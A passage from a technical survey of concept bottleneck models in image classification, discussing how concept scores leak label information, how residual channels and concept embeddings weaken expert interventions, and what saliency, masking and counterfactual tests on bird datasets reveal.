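The training data lists the concepts in each image but usually not their locations. If two concepts always occur together, the encoder cannot learn from the data which pixels belong to which concept. Enough weaker correlations can have a similar effect.

Raman and colleagues give a bound for an encoder that never examines the concept itself. It knows some other concepts perfectly and has $s$ rules, such as "if the breast is white, the tail is white". Each rule applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of the images and, when it applies, is right with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The encoder follows the first rule that applies and answers "absent" if none does. Its error is then at most

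$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s .$$

The first term covers rules that give the wrong answer, and the second covers images to which no rule applies. With ten rules that each apply to 30% of birds and are right 95% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.078$. The encoder could therefore be 92% accurate about tails without using any tail pixels. However, the proof assumes that the rules apply and fail independently, which is often untrue of correlated concepts. The formula is therefore more useful for illustrating the problem than for predicting errors on real data.

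Labelling concepts per species, as CUB does, makes the shortcut even easier, because recognising the species from any part of the bird is enough to get every label right. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* that even male and female mallards share one list of concepts, although they look quite different.

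High concept accuracy on CUB can be a warning sign. Ordinary CBMs match the species-level labels at least about 95% of the time, although the per-image annotations match those labels only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the CBMs score higher because they predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible. Annotators' mistakes lower the 82% figure somewhat, but even the annotations they were most certain of match the species-level labels only about 84% of the time.

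### What saliency maps show

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, compared joint and independent training. They first trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. For comparison, they also gave a label head the true value of that concept. The table shows the root mean square error of the predicted grade.

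| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and much better than the true value of that concept allows. Its one score must have carried other information about the grade. The independent model stayed close to the reference. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that does what CBMs are meant to do.

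But when they examined which pixels the encoders used, they found the same problem in both. A saliency map gives each pixel a number for its influence on a concept score, and they computed these maps in three ways. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$, here random noise, to the actual image $x$. For pixel $i$ and concept $j$, it gives

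$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The maps for "wing pattern" were averages of separate maps for solid, spotted and striped wings. In both models, they covered the entire bird instead of the wing. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model. Both models predicted these concepts correctly, on images they had been trained on. Independent training removed the incentive to put label information into the scores, but it did not make the encoder use the right body part.

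Furby and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a concept's score back to the pixels by dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The maps again covered most of the bird under every training scheme tested, and the eye was often the most influential feature. Different concepts with similar scores also had similar maps. On average, the most influential pixel was about 100 pixels from the right body part, in images 299 pixels wide. With Integrated Gradients, the distance was about a third greater in the same model, so part of the measured distance comes from the method rather than the encoder.

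Each map describes one image and one model, and does not show how the score would change if the leg were missing. A map that covers the whole bird might mean that the encoder ignores the leg, or that it uses the body to locate the leg. A map centred on the leg would not show that the encoder measures the leg's colour rather than its shape. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. Finding out what a score depends on requires changing the image and computing the score again.

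### Changing parts of the image

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, Raman and colleagues tested in three ways whether a concept's score depends on parts of the image outside the concept's region. They searched for the changes outside that region that moved the score the most, compared real images that share the concept but differ elsewhere, and masked one region at a time.

The search used artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. Each concept recorded which shape was at one position, and the shapes were chosen independently of one another. Every encoder identified the shapes perfectly, but changes outside a concept's region could still move its score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in encoders with seven layers. Scores moved more in deeper encoders, even when the number of parameters stayed the same.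 Measures of how much the scores reveal about other concepts stayed low at every depth, because they compare scores with labels without changing the input.

Correlated concepts cannot explain this result. But the search can produce images unlike any in the data, so it shows what could change a score, not what usually determines it. Masking results for the same kind of encoder were much more reassuring, since hiding the concept's own shape changed the score by 0.500, while hiding another shape changed it by only 0.052.

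The masking results on photographs of birds were not reassuring. The table shows the average change in a concept score after masking, both for CUB, the bird dataset, and for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. A label-free CBM gets its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels, and a concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector.

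| Dataset | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Seven-layer CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

For the bird models, it made almost no difference whether the mask covered the relevant part. In one example, hiding the tail did not change the predicted tail colour. The labels partly reward this behaviour, because "white tail" stays correct for a white-tailed species even when the tail is out of view.

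Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models as a possible remedy, partly because the search changed those models' scores less. Saralajew and colleagues take the small numbers in the masking test to mean that the scores are insensitive to the concept's region. That seems the better reading, because a score that depends on the tail should change a lot when the tail is masked.

Their own test supports this. When they blurred the body part that belonged to a concept, the scores of a concept embedding model fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone inspecting the concept scores would not have found out why the prediction changed.

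*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tests whether encoders predict concepts from the right bird part and finds that those in earlier CBMs often do not. It suggests that the cause is average pooling, which averages features over the whole image and so discards their positions. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) finds similar problems in label-free CBMs and tries to fix them by learning a typical local image feature for each concept.

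An encoder forced to use small areas can still use the wrong ones. In the network that Saralajew and colleagues limited to small patches, each score comes from a single area of 33 by 33 pixels, which they could locate without a saliency map. With species-level labels, the chosen patch was near the right part for 80% of the concepts about the bird's head but only 18% of those about its body. The encoder often used the head, which is distinctive for many species, to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

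### Training data that separates the concepts

The choice of labels therefore makes a difference. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested how far better data can solve the problem. They generated images of three playing cards on a varied background. The concepts were the individual cards, and the label was the rank of the poker hand. In one dataset they drew the cards at random, and in another they balanced the types of hand. Every label described cards visible in that image.

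In these two datasets, about 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card. A network trained without concept labels put only 30% to 40% there, about what an even spread over three cards would give. The same saliency method produced the figures for all the models, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In a third dataset, each type of hand always contained the same three cards. The labels were still accurate for every image, but most of the maps highlighted the wrong cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, occurred only together, so the encoder could use either card to predict both. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand with different cards, and the encoder learned to use the right card for it. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three datasets, so it didn't show whether the encoder was using the right cards.

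The evidence from real chest x-rays is weaker. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 images with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports. The relevance maps differed visibly between concepts with per-image labels, but were nearly the same for every concept when all images with findings shared one fixed set of concepts. Even with per-image labels, less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the areas radiologists had outlined, and the fixed labels did better for some concepts, such as "lung opacity". These results support the claim that varied labels help the encoder tell concepts apart, but they don't show that it reliably uses the right region.

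Koh and colleagues had found a related benefit in 2020 with the TravelingBirds dataset. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. They shuffled the pairings in the test images, so robins might appear on grassland instead.

| Model | Species error | Concept error |
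|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The CBMs did better because many species share each concept. Black wings appeared against many backgrounds during training, so no single background predicted them well. The principle is the same as with the four of clubs.

The new backgrounds still roughly doubled the CBMs' concept error, which had been about 3% on the ordinary photographs. The number of wrong concepts per bird rose from about four to about eight out of 112. The test also moved each bird to its new background intact, so an encoder that infers wing colour from the bird's head would still pass easily. Koh and colleagues caution that CBMs will not be more robust for every choice of concepts or every change in the data.

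### Birds with one feature changed

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. They then checked whether models trained on CUB detected the new attribute and recognised that the old one was gone.

| Model or people | Concept accuracy on CUB | New attribute detected | Old attribute judged absent |
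|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species-level labels | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint CBM, species-level labels | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 85.3% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Joint CBM, per-image labels | 86.0% | 27.1% | 67.1% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The CBMs with the highest accuracy on CUB missed the new attribute more often than they found it. This could partly reflect a tendency to answer "absent", since most concepts are absent from most birds. But the models with species-level labels also still reported the old attribute about half the time, which that tendency cannot explain. They seem to have recognised the species and supplied its usual features. The generated pictures may also have confused the models in other ways, although people had little trouble with them.

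Per-image labels made the models better at detecting that the old attribute was gone, but no better at detecting the new one. CUB's per-image labels are noisy, and relabelling the photographs does not add new combinations of attributes, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. In the card experiments, the labels were accurate and the cards appeared in many combinations, and Furby and colleagues consider both conditions critical.

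Concept accuracy measures whether a score matches the label on images like those in the training set. It cannot show whether the score would change if the concept changed and the rest of the bird stayed the same, but a user who reads "yellow crown" as a reason for a prediction assumes that it would. Koh and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that an encoder relying on spurious correlations can reach high concept accuracy if the validation images contain the same correlations.

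The distinction also affects interventions. If a bill score actually follows the species, a label head trained on the encoder's scores learns to use it as general evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues argue that when a user examines the bill and corrects the score, the new value means something different from what the label head learned, though they did not test interventions directly. An independently trained label head avoids this mismatch, but until someone corrects the scores, they can still describe a typical member of the species instead of the bird in the photograph.

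## Residual channels that run beside the concepts

Information can also bypass the concept scores through a residual channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that a user cannot interpret or correct. Designers accept this because an incomplete list of concepts can make a model much less accurate.

### What an incomplete concept list costs

Marcou and colleagues measured this drawback on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals with 85 concepts. For the incomplete version of AwA2, they kept only 9 concepts. They also trained a linear head on the true concept values to see how well it could do if the encoder made no mistakes.

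| Dataset | Concepts | Hard CBM | Standard network | Linear head with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 69.6% | 68.6% | 100% |
| CUB-Incomplete | 22 | 47.9% | 64.8% | 84.9% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 92.3% | 92.9% | 100% |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 9 | 68.2% | 92.5% | 76.2% |

The bottleneck barely lowers accuracy when the concept list is complete, but lowers it by 17 points on CUB and 24 on AwA2 when the list is incomplete, apparently for different reasons. On AwA2-Incomplete, a linear head reaches only 76.2% even with the true values of the nine concepts, so a more accurate concept encoder would not close the gap. On CUB-Incomplete, a linear head with the true values would reach 84.9%, well above the standard network. The hard CBM falls short there largely because it gets some concepts wrong, and with only 22 concepts, there are few others to make up for a mistake. A residual channel can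 help in both cases, by supplying either information that the concepts leave out or a second estimate of the same concepts.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, give an example where the information missing from the concepts is easy to calculate. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images of 100 kinds of objects in 20 groups of five, with the groups as concepts and the kinds as labels. Identifying one of 100 equally common kinds takes 6.64 bits, and the group supplies 4.32 of them. The remaining 2.32 bits identify the kind within its group, so a model given only the group can be right at most 20% of the time. Their CBM reached 11% accuracy, and adding a residual channel raised this to 60%.

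Espinosa Zarlenga argues against relying on a longer concept list, because labels are expensive and designers can't know in advance which concepts a task will need. Methods that collect concepts automatically from pretrained models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. Language models with concept layers face the same tradeoff, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) keeps a residual channel because removing it made the model markedly less capable.

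### One formula for the main designs

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these models with one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z).$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible concept values and $z$ over the possible contents of the residual channel. The concept encoder computes $p(c \mid x)$, another part of the network computes $p(z \mid x)$, and the label head computes $p(y \mid c, z)$. If the network produces single values for $c$ and $z$ instead of distributions, the sum has only one term and the prediction is $f(\hat{c}, \hat{z})$.

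In the bird model without a bill concept, the channel might supply the shape of the bill. Suppose that, for one photograph, the encoder gives black wings a probability of 0.9 and the channel gives a hooked bill a probability of 0.7. Species A has both, so its probability is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. If a user confirms that the wings are black, the 0.9 becomes 1 and the probability of species A rises to 0.7.

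The intervention changes $p(c \mid x)$ and leaves $p(z \mid x)$ as it was. That causes no trouble here, because the channel has nothing to do with wings. If $z$ also depended on wing colour, it would still reflect the encoder's original mistake after the user had corrected the score. (The formula treats $c$ and $z$ as independent once the input is known. Marcou and colleagues drop that assumption in their own model, so that correcting a concept can update the channel too.)

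The main designs differ in what $z$ contains and in how the head uses it.

| Design | Contents of $z$ | Use in the label head |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM | Unlabelled units | Extra inputs beside the concept scores |
| Post-hoc CBM with a residual predictor (PCBM-h) | One number per label | Added to the score from the concepts |
| CBM with unsupervised concepts (CBM-AUC) | Unlabelled concepts, and a weight for every concept | Each concept multiplied by its weight, then summed |
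| Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) | The choice of one logical rule from a learned list | The rule applied to the concepts |

**Hybrid CBMs** have the simplest residual channel. The bottleneck has $k$ labelled units and $\gamma$ unlabelled ones, and the head receives all $k + \gamma$. Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept experiment used such a channel with $\gamma = 1$, and the spare unit did not reliably encode the missing concept.

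In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested much wider hybrids on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The hybrids predicted labels about as well as ordinary networks and concepts about as accurately as other CBMs. But correcting the concepts had little effect on the predicted label, so after several corrections the hybrids predicted labels less accurately than even plain CBMs. Deliberately wrong corrections also did little harm. The heads had evidently learned to rely on the unlabelled units.

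**PCBM-h** starts from a network that someone has already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built it in four steps:

1. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images with and without it and fitted a flat boundary between the two sets of feature vectors. The direction perpendicular to the boundary became the concept's vector $v_i$.
2. They computed the concept score of a new image from its features $h$ as $\hat{c}_i = \langle h, v_i \rangle / \lVert v_i \rVert^2$.
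3. They trained a sparse linear head $f$ on these scores and then froze it.
4. They trained a linear residual predictor $r$ on the features by minimising $L_y(f(\hat{c}) + r(h),\, y)$.

On CIFAR-100, with 170 general visual concepts, accuracy was 52.0% without the residual predictor and 68.0% with it, against 70.1% for the original model. On CUB, with the usual 112 concepts, the three figures were 58.8%, 61.0% and 61.2%, so there was much less accuracy to recover.

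This recovery is less informative than it looks. The concept scores are linear in $h$, and so is $r$. If the rows of $V$ turn features into scores and $w$ holds the head's weights for one label, the total logit, leaving out constants, is

$$w^\top V h + w_r^\top h = (V^\top w + w_r)^\top h .$$

With the right $w_r$, the sum can equal any linear classifier of the features, whatever the concepts contribute. On CIFAR-100, the original model in the comparison was a linear classifier of those features, so $r$ could in principle have matched it without any concepts.

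The order of training protects the concepts to some extent, because $r$ only has to correct the frozen head's errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that $r$ mostly changed wrong predictions and left confident ones alone. They warn, though, that $r$ may dominate when the concepts are too weak.

Because the head is frozen, correcting a concept score changes $f(\hat{c})$, and therefore the logit, by the same amount with or without $r$. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) later reported results consistent with this. The residual predictor slightly improved average performance but did not significantly change how steeply accuracy rose with interventions. Plain post-hoc CBMs already responded poorly to interventions on the datasets tested, and adding the residual left that response poor.

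**CBM-AUC** adds concepts that nobody has named. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, compare them to the know-how that people use in decisions without putting it into words. The score for a label is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, c_i(x),$$

where the sum covers labelled and unlabelled concepts, and a second network computes the weights $\theta_i(x)$ afresh for each image. One extra loss encourages the concepts to retain information about the image. Another penalises weights that change quickly as the features change, so that the head behaves almost like a fixed linear model for similar images. On CUB, a joint CBM with 112 concepts had a species error of 19.9%. Adding 16 unlabelled concepts along with the new head lowered it to 18.3%, and adding 144 lowered it to 17.7%.

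Debot and Marra count both the unlabelled concepts and the weights as part of the residual channel. In an extreme case, if the list includes "has feathers", which is 1 for every bird, the weight on that concept can carry the entire prediction, even in a model with no unlabelled concepts. Correcting the wing score has a similar problem, because the correction's effect depends on a weight that the network computed from the same photograph in which it scored the wings wrongly.

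**Rule selection** seems to leave the channel much less room. CMR learns a list of logical rules, the channel picks one of them for each input, and the head applies it to the concepts. A user can read the rule and check it. But the choice of rule carries information too. Take the earlier example of predicting migration from wing colour, and suppose the list contains two rules:

- The bird migrates if its wings are black.
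- The bird migrates if its wings are not black.

For any bird, exactly one of these rules gives "yes", so the network can produce either answer by choosing the rule. Every explanation then refers to the wings, although the wings carry no information about migration. If the encoder gets the wings wrong but the prediction is right, correcting the wings makes the prediction wrong.

Debot and Marra describe a similar problem in a model that composes a new rule for each input. If all five of a bird's concepts are present, the rule might require all five, require only two, or just be "true". All three rules give the same correct label, and a user cannot tell why the network used one rather than another.

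### Why the channel takes over

Designers intend the channel to carry what the concepts lack, but the label loss does not favour labelled inputs over unlabelled ones. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a single concept $c$ determines the label, and the channel contains an exact copy of it, $z = c$. The label head computes the logit

$$\ell = w_c\, c + w_z\, z - 2, \qquad w_c + w_z = 4,$$

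and predicts "yes" when $\ell > 0$. If the concept is present, the logit is $4 - 2 = 2$, and if it is absent, the logit is −2. This holds however the total of 4 is split between the two weights, so every split fits the training data equally well.

The split matters only when someone intervenes. Suppose the encoder misses a concept that is present, so that $c$ and $z$ are both 0 and the logit is −2. If a user sets $c$ to 1 while $z$ stays at 0, the new logit is $w_c - 2$, so the prediction becomes correct only if $w_c$ is above 2. With $w_c = 4$, the logit rises to 2 and the prediction is corrected. With $w_c = 0.5$, it rises only to −1.5, which moves the probability of "yes" from 12% to 18%.

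The problem gets worse when the residual channel carries more copies of the concept. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and for a fixed total this sum is smallest when all the weights are equal. If the weights on the concept and its $R$ copies total 4, the concept's own weight is therefore $4/(R + 1)$.

| Copies in the channel | Weight on the concept | Logit after correction |
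|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.19 | −1.81 |
| 500 | 0.008 | −1.99 |

The weight can be split equally even without the penalty, because gradient descent makes the same update to the weights of identical inputs, so weights that start out equal stay equal. A channel with few units can also have a large effect, because an unlabelled unit often has no upper limit, whereas a concept probability can't exceed 1. If a single unit equals $3c$, the smallest weights that fit are 0.4 on the concept and 1.2 on the unit, which reduces the concept's weight as much as nine copies of $c$ would.

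These numbers overstate the effect because units in a real channel are not exact copies. Marcou and colleagues found that interventions still worked with 20 residual units. With 500, interventions barely changed accuracy unless the researchers added a loss to prevent this.

The weights of trained models show the same tendency. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid CBM with 22 CUB concepts and 500 unlabelled units, and listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, only 2.0 of the five matched those of an independently trained CBM, while two independent CBMs with different random starts shared 4.45. Adding a loss on predictions made from the true concepts raised the hybrid's overlap to 4.31, so the channel's size alone does not make it dominate.

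Zabounidis and colleagues tested the dependence by replacing one part of the bottleneck at a time. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones or with predictions from another random image, or they put arbitrary values in the residual channel.

| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Concepts from another image | Arbitrary residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
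| CUB, with residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, no residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, with residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |

On CUB, the head could have ignored the residual channel, because the concept list is complete and the head received the true concepts during training. Yet giving it concepts from the wrong bird lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, while putting arbitrary values in the channel lowered it almost to chance. Supplying the true concepts still raised accuracy from 79% to 93%, so an ordinary intervention test would have made the model look responsive to its concepts.

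On CIFAR-100, the channel must have encoded most of the group information again. If it had held only the missing 2.32 bits, which identify one of the five kinds in a group, the model would have been right at most 5% of the time when given a randomly chosen group, because that group is correct only one time in 20. The model was instead right 59% of the time.

### When the label head is too simple

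A head that is too simple encourages use of the channel, just as it encourages leakage in the concept scores, even if the concept list is complete. Debot and Marra also use the example of a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a function called exclusive-or, or XOR. To see why a linear head fails, suppose it answers "yes" when $w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b > 0$. It has to satisfy

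$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0,$$

for the cases where neither concept is present, only the first is, and only the second is. Adding the last two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Since $b$ is negative, $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is larger still, so the head also answers "yes" when both concepts are present, which is wrong.

A residual channel solves the problem by combining the concepts itself. In Debot and Marra's example, one unlabelled unit is 1 when only the first concept is present, and another is 1 when only the second is. The head adds the two units and needs no weight on the concepts, so correcting the concepts has no effect on its output.

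Interventions can also do active harm. Suppose instead that the channel has one unit, $z$, which is 1 when both concepts are present, and that the head computes

$$\ell = c_1 + c_2 - 2z - 0.5 .$$

This gives −0.5 when neither or both are present and 0.5 when exactly one is, so it solves the task. It also puts large positive weights on both concepts, which makes the model look as if it relies on them properly. If both concepts are present but the encoder misses the second, then $z = 0$, the logit is 0.5, and the model wrongly answers "yes". When a user corrects the second concept, $z$ keeps its old value, so the logit rises to 1.5 and the correct intervention pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

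Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models with linear heads on an XOR task in which the two concepts were whether each of two numbers exceeds 0.5. Plain CBMs predicted the label much less accurately than hybrids did, although all the models predicted the concepts about equally well.

Debot and Marra found the same dependence with MNIST-Addition, where the input is two images of digits and the label is their sum. The concepts identify both digits, so they determine the sum. But a linear head that scores each possible sum separately has the same problem as with XOR. For the sum 9, it has to accept 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 and reject 0 + 8 and 1 + 9. The accepted pairs and the rejected pairs contain the same digits in the same positions, so the two accepted scores add up to the same total as the two rejected scores, and no cutoff can separate them. Models with linear heads were accurate when they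 depended on the channel and very inaccurate when they didn't.

Models with more flexible heads could have computed the sum from the digits alone, but when Debot and Marra trained such models only for accuracy, the models' predictions still often changed once the channel no longer depended on the input. A more flexible head therefore removes the need for the channel but doesn't solve the copying problem.

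### Missing facts, copies and combinations

A residual channel can thus hold facts that the concepts leave out, copies of the concepts, and combinations of them. Conditional mutual information distinguishes the first from the other two. Given the true concepts $C$, missing facts still add information about the label, so $I(Y; Z \mid C) > 0$, while copies and combinations add none.

The designer wanted the channel to carry facts that the concepts leave out. If it carries only the shape of the bird's bill, accuracy improves and a correction to the wings still has its full effect. However, the concepts then explain only part of the prediction, and a user who can see that the bill is hooked has no score to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since a CBM without the channel would explain no more and would be less accurate. That seems right when the missing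 fact is the shape of the bill, but the channel can just as easily pick up the background of the photograph, and a user could not tell this from the concept scores.

Copies of concepts in the residual channel add little or no accuracy, though they may help somewhat when the encoder is unreliable, because two imperfect estimates of wing colour can be better than one. They mainly weaken interventions. They also make the head's weights misleading, since a concept with a small weight may still matter a great deal through its copies.

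When a residual channel copies concept information, it can also make edits to the whole model less effective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a misleading pattern, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on data without it, such as tables without dogs. They then set the weight of "dog" for the label "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Averaged over ten such cases, this improved accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain post-hoc CBM but by 5.8 in PCBM-h. They suggest that the residual predictor still held information about the dog.

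The difference nearly disappeared in the user study, where 30 people chose which concepts to remove in nine cases. Accuracy improved by 9.9 points without the residual predictor and 9.4 with it. This study took its concepts from a model trained on images and captions, and people usually removed several at once, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Information left in the residual channel can weaken an edit, but how much varies from case to case.

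Combinations are harder to handle because a simple head may need them. Training the channel to be independent of the concepts would remove the combinations along with the copies. Debot and Marra point out that, under this training, if the concepts are complete, the choice of rule could no longer depend on anything relevant to the label, so it would become effectively random and accuracy would collapse.

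The alternative is a head flexible enough to compute the combinations from the concepts. Correcting a concept then also updates the combinations that depend on it, which was impossible in the XOR example. This head is harder to read than a list of weights, but with a simple head, the important step in a task like XOR happens in units that nobody can interpret.

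## Concept embeddings, which carry extra information inside the bottleneck

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which makes room inside the bottleneck for information that the concept labels leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the design in 2022 as an alternative to hybrid CBMs, which put this information in unlabelled units beside the bottleneck and so made corrections ineffective. They reasoned that extra capacity would do less harm if all of it belonged to labelled concepts, because a correction could then switch a concept's whole vector.

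### Two vectors for each concept

A CEM makes a prediction in five steps:

1. A network computes a feature vector $h$ from the photograph.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors of $m$ numbers: $\mathbf{c}_i^+$, which stands for "present", and $\mathbf{c}_i^-$, which stands for "absent".
3. A scoring layer, shared by all the concepts, computes the concept score $\hat{c}_i$ from the two vectors. The score lies between 0 and 1.
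4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score:
$$\mathbf{e}_i = \hat{c}_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{c}_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^- .$$
5. It joins the $k$ mixed vectors end to end and passes them to the label head, which is usually linear.

Training minimises the same weighted sum of label loss and concept loss as in a joint CBM. For CUB, the model uses 112 concepts with 16 numbers per vector, so the head receives 1,792 numbers while a user sees 112 scores.

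An intervention changes the score. If the model gives "has black wings" a score of 0.1 and the user knows that the wings are black, setting the score to 1 replaces $0.1\,\mathbf{c}^+ + 0.9\,\mathbf{c}^-$ with $\mathbf{c}^+$. But $\mathbf{c}^+$ is not a fixed code for black wings. Both vectors depend on $h$, so they differ from one photograph to the next. Rearranging the mixture shows which parts a correction leaves alone:

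$$\mathbf{e}_i = \tfrac12\left(\mathbf{c}_i^+ + \mathbf{c}_i^-\right) + \left(\hat{c}_i - \tfrac12\right)\left(\mathbf{c}_i^+ - \mathbf{c}_i^-\right).$$

The user controls only $\hat{c}_i$. The average of the two vectors stays in the bottleneck whatever the user does, and the difference between them also comes from the photograph.

Suppose the earlier example of predicting migration from wing colour uses the vectors $\mathbf{c}^+ = (1, s)$ and $\mathbf{c}^- = (0, s)$, where $s$ is 1 if the bird migrates and −1 if it doesn't. The mixed vector is then $(\hat{c}, s)$. A head that relies on $s$ predicts migration perfectly before and after any correction, including a wrong one. The same correction erased the hidden information when each concept had a single score, but here it leaves $s$ unchanged, so $s$ works like a residual channel.

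### The case for richer vectors

The designers' main argument for CEMs is that they stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete. The table gives label accuracies measured in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Concepts | Joint CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.0% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 71.2% |
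| CUB-Incomplete | 22 | 56.5% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 87.5% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 9 | 76.3% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 89.3% |

When 90 of CUB's concepts are removed, the joint CBM loses more than 14 points and the CEM loses about 2. The CEM also does slightly better than the standard network on all four datasets, so the concept labels may help it learn the task.

An artificial task from the 2022 paper shows how much information the vectors can add. The input describes two random arrows in the plane, and the label is whether they are less than 90 degrees apart. Each of the two concepts is which side of a fixed line one arrow points to. Two arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart 75% of the time, and two on opposite sides only 25% of the time. The true concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, and a head can reach that only by comparing them,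 which is the XOR problem that a linear head can't solve. The joint CBM scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The CEM scored 97%, so its vectors must have carried information about the arrows that the concepts leave out.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM on 28 of CUB's concepts, then used linear probes to predict the other 84 from its bottleneck. The probes were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid CBM of the same size. They took this as evidence that the CEM's representation is more interpretable, but it also means the vectors hold a lot of information that a user can't see in the 28 concept scores. Since CUB's concept labels are fixed for each species, any representation that identifies the species would do well on this test.

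The designers' stronger evidence for CEMs comes from correcting concepts. On CelebA, where the six labelled concepts leave out two attributes that the label depends on, CEMs gained much more from corrections than CBMs did, regardless of how the CBMs were trained. On CUB with all its concepts, independently trained CBMs tended to gain more than CEMs from correct interventions, but they lost accuracy quickly when the interventions were wrong, while CEMs could tolerate a few wrong ones. The designers suggest that the wrongly chosen vector still carries useful information about the label. This helps when experts make mistakes, but it also makes the prediction depend less on what the expert entered.

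### Random interventions during training

CEMs respond well to corrections largely because of a training method called RandInt. For each training example, RandInt independently sets each concept score to its true value with probability $p_{\text{int}}$. The usual setting is 0.25, so the method corrects about 28 of the 112 scores for a CUB photograph each time the model trains on it.

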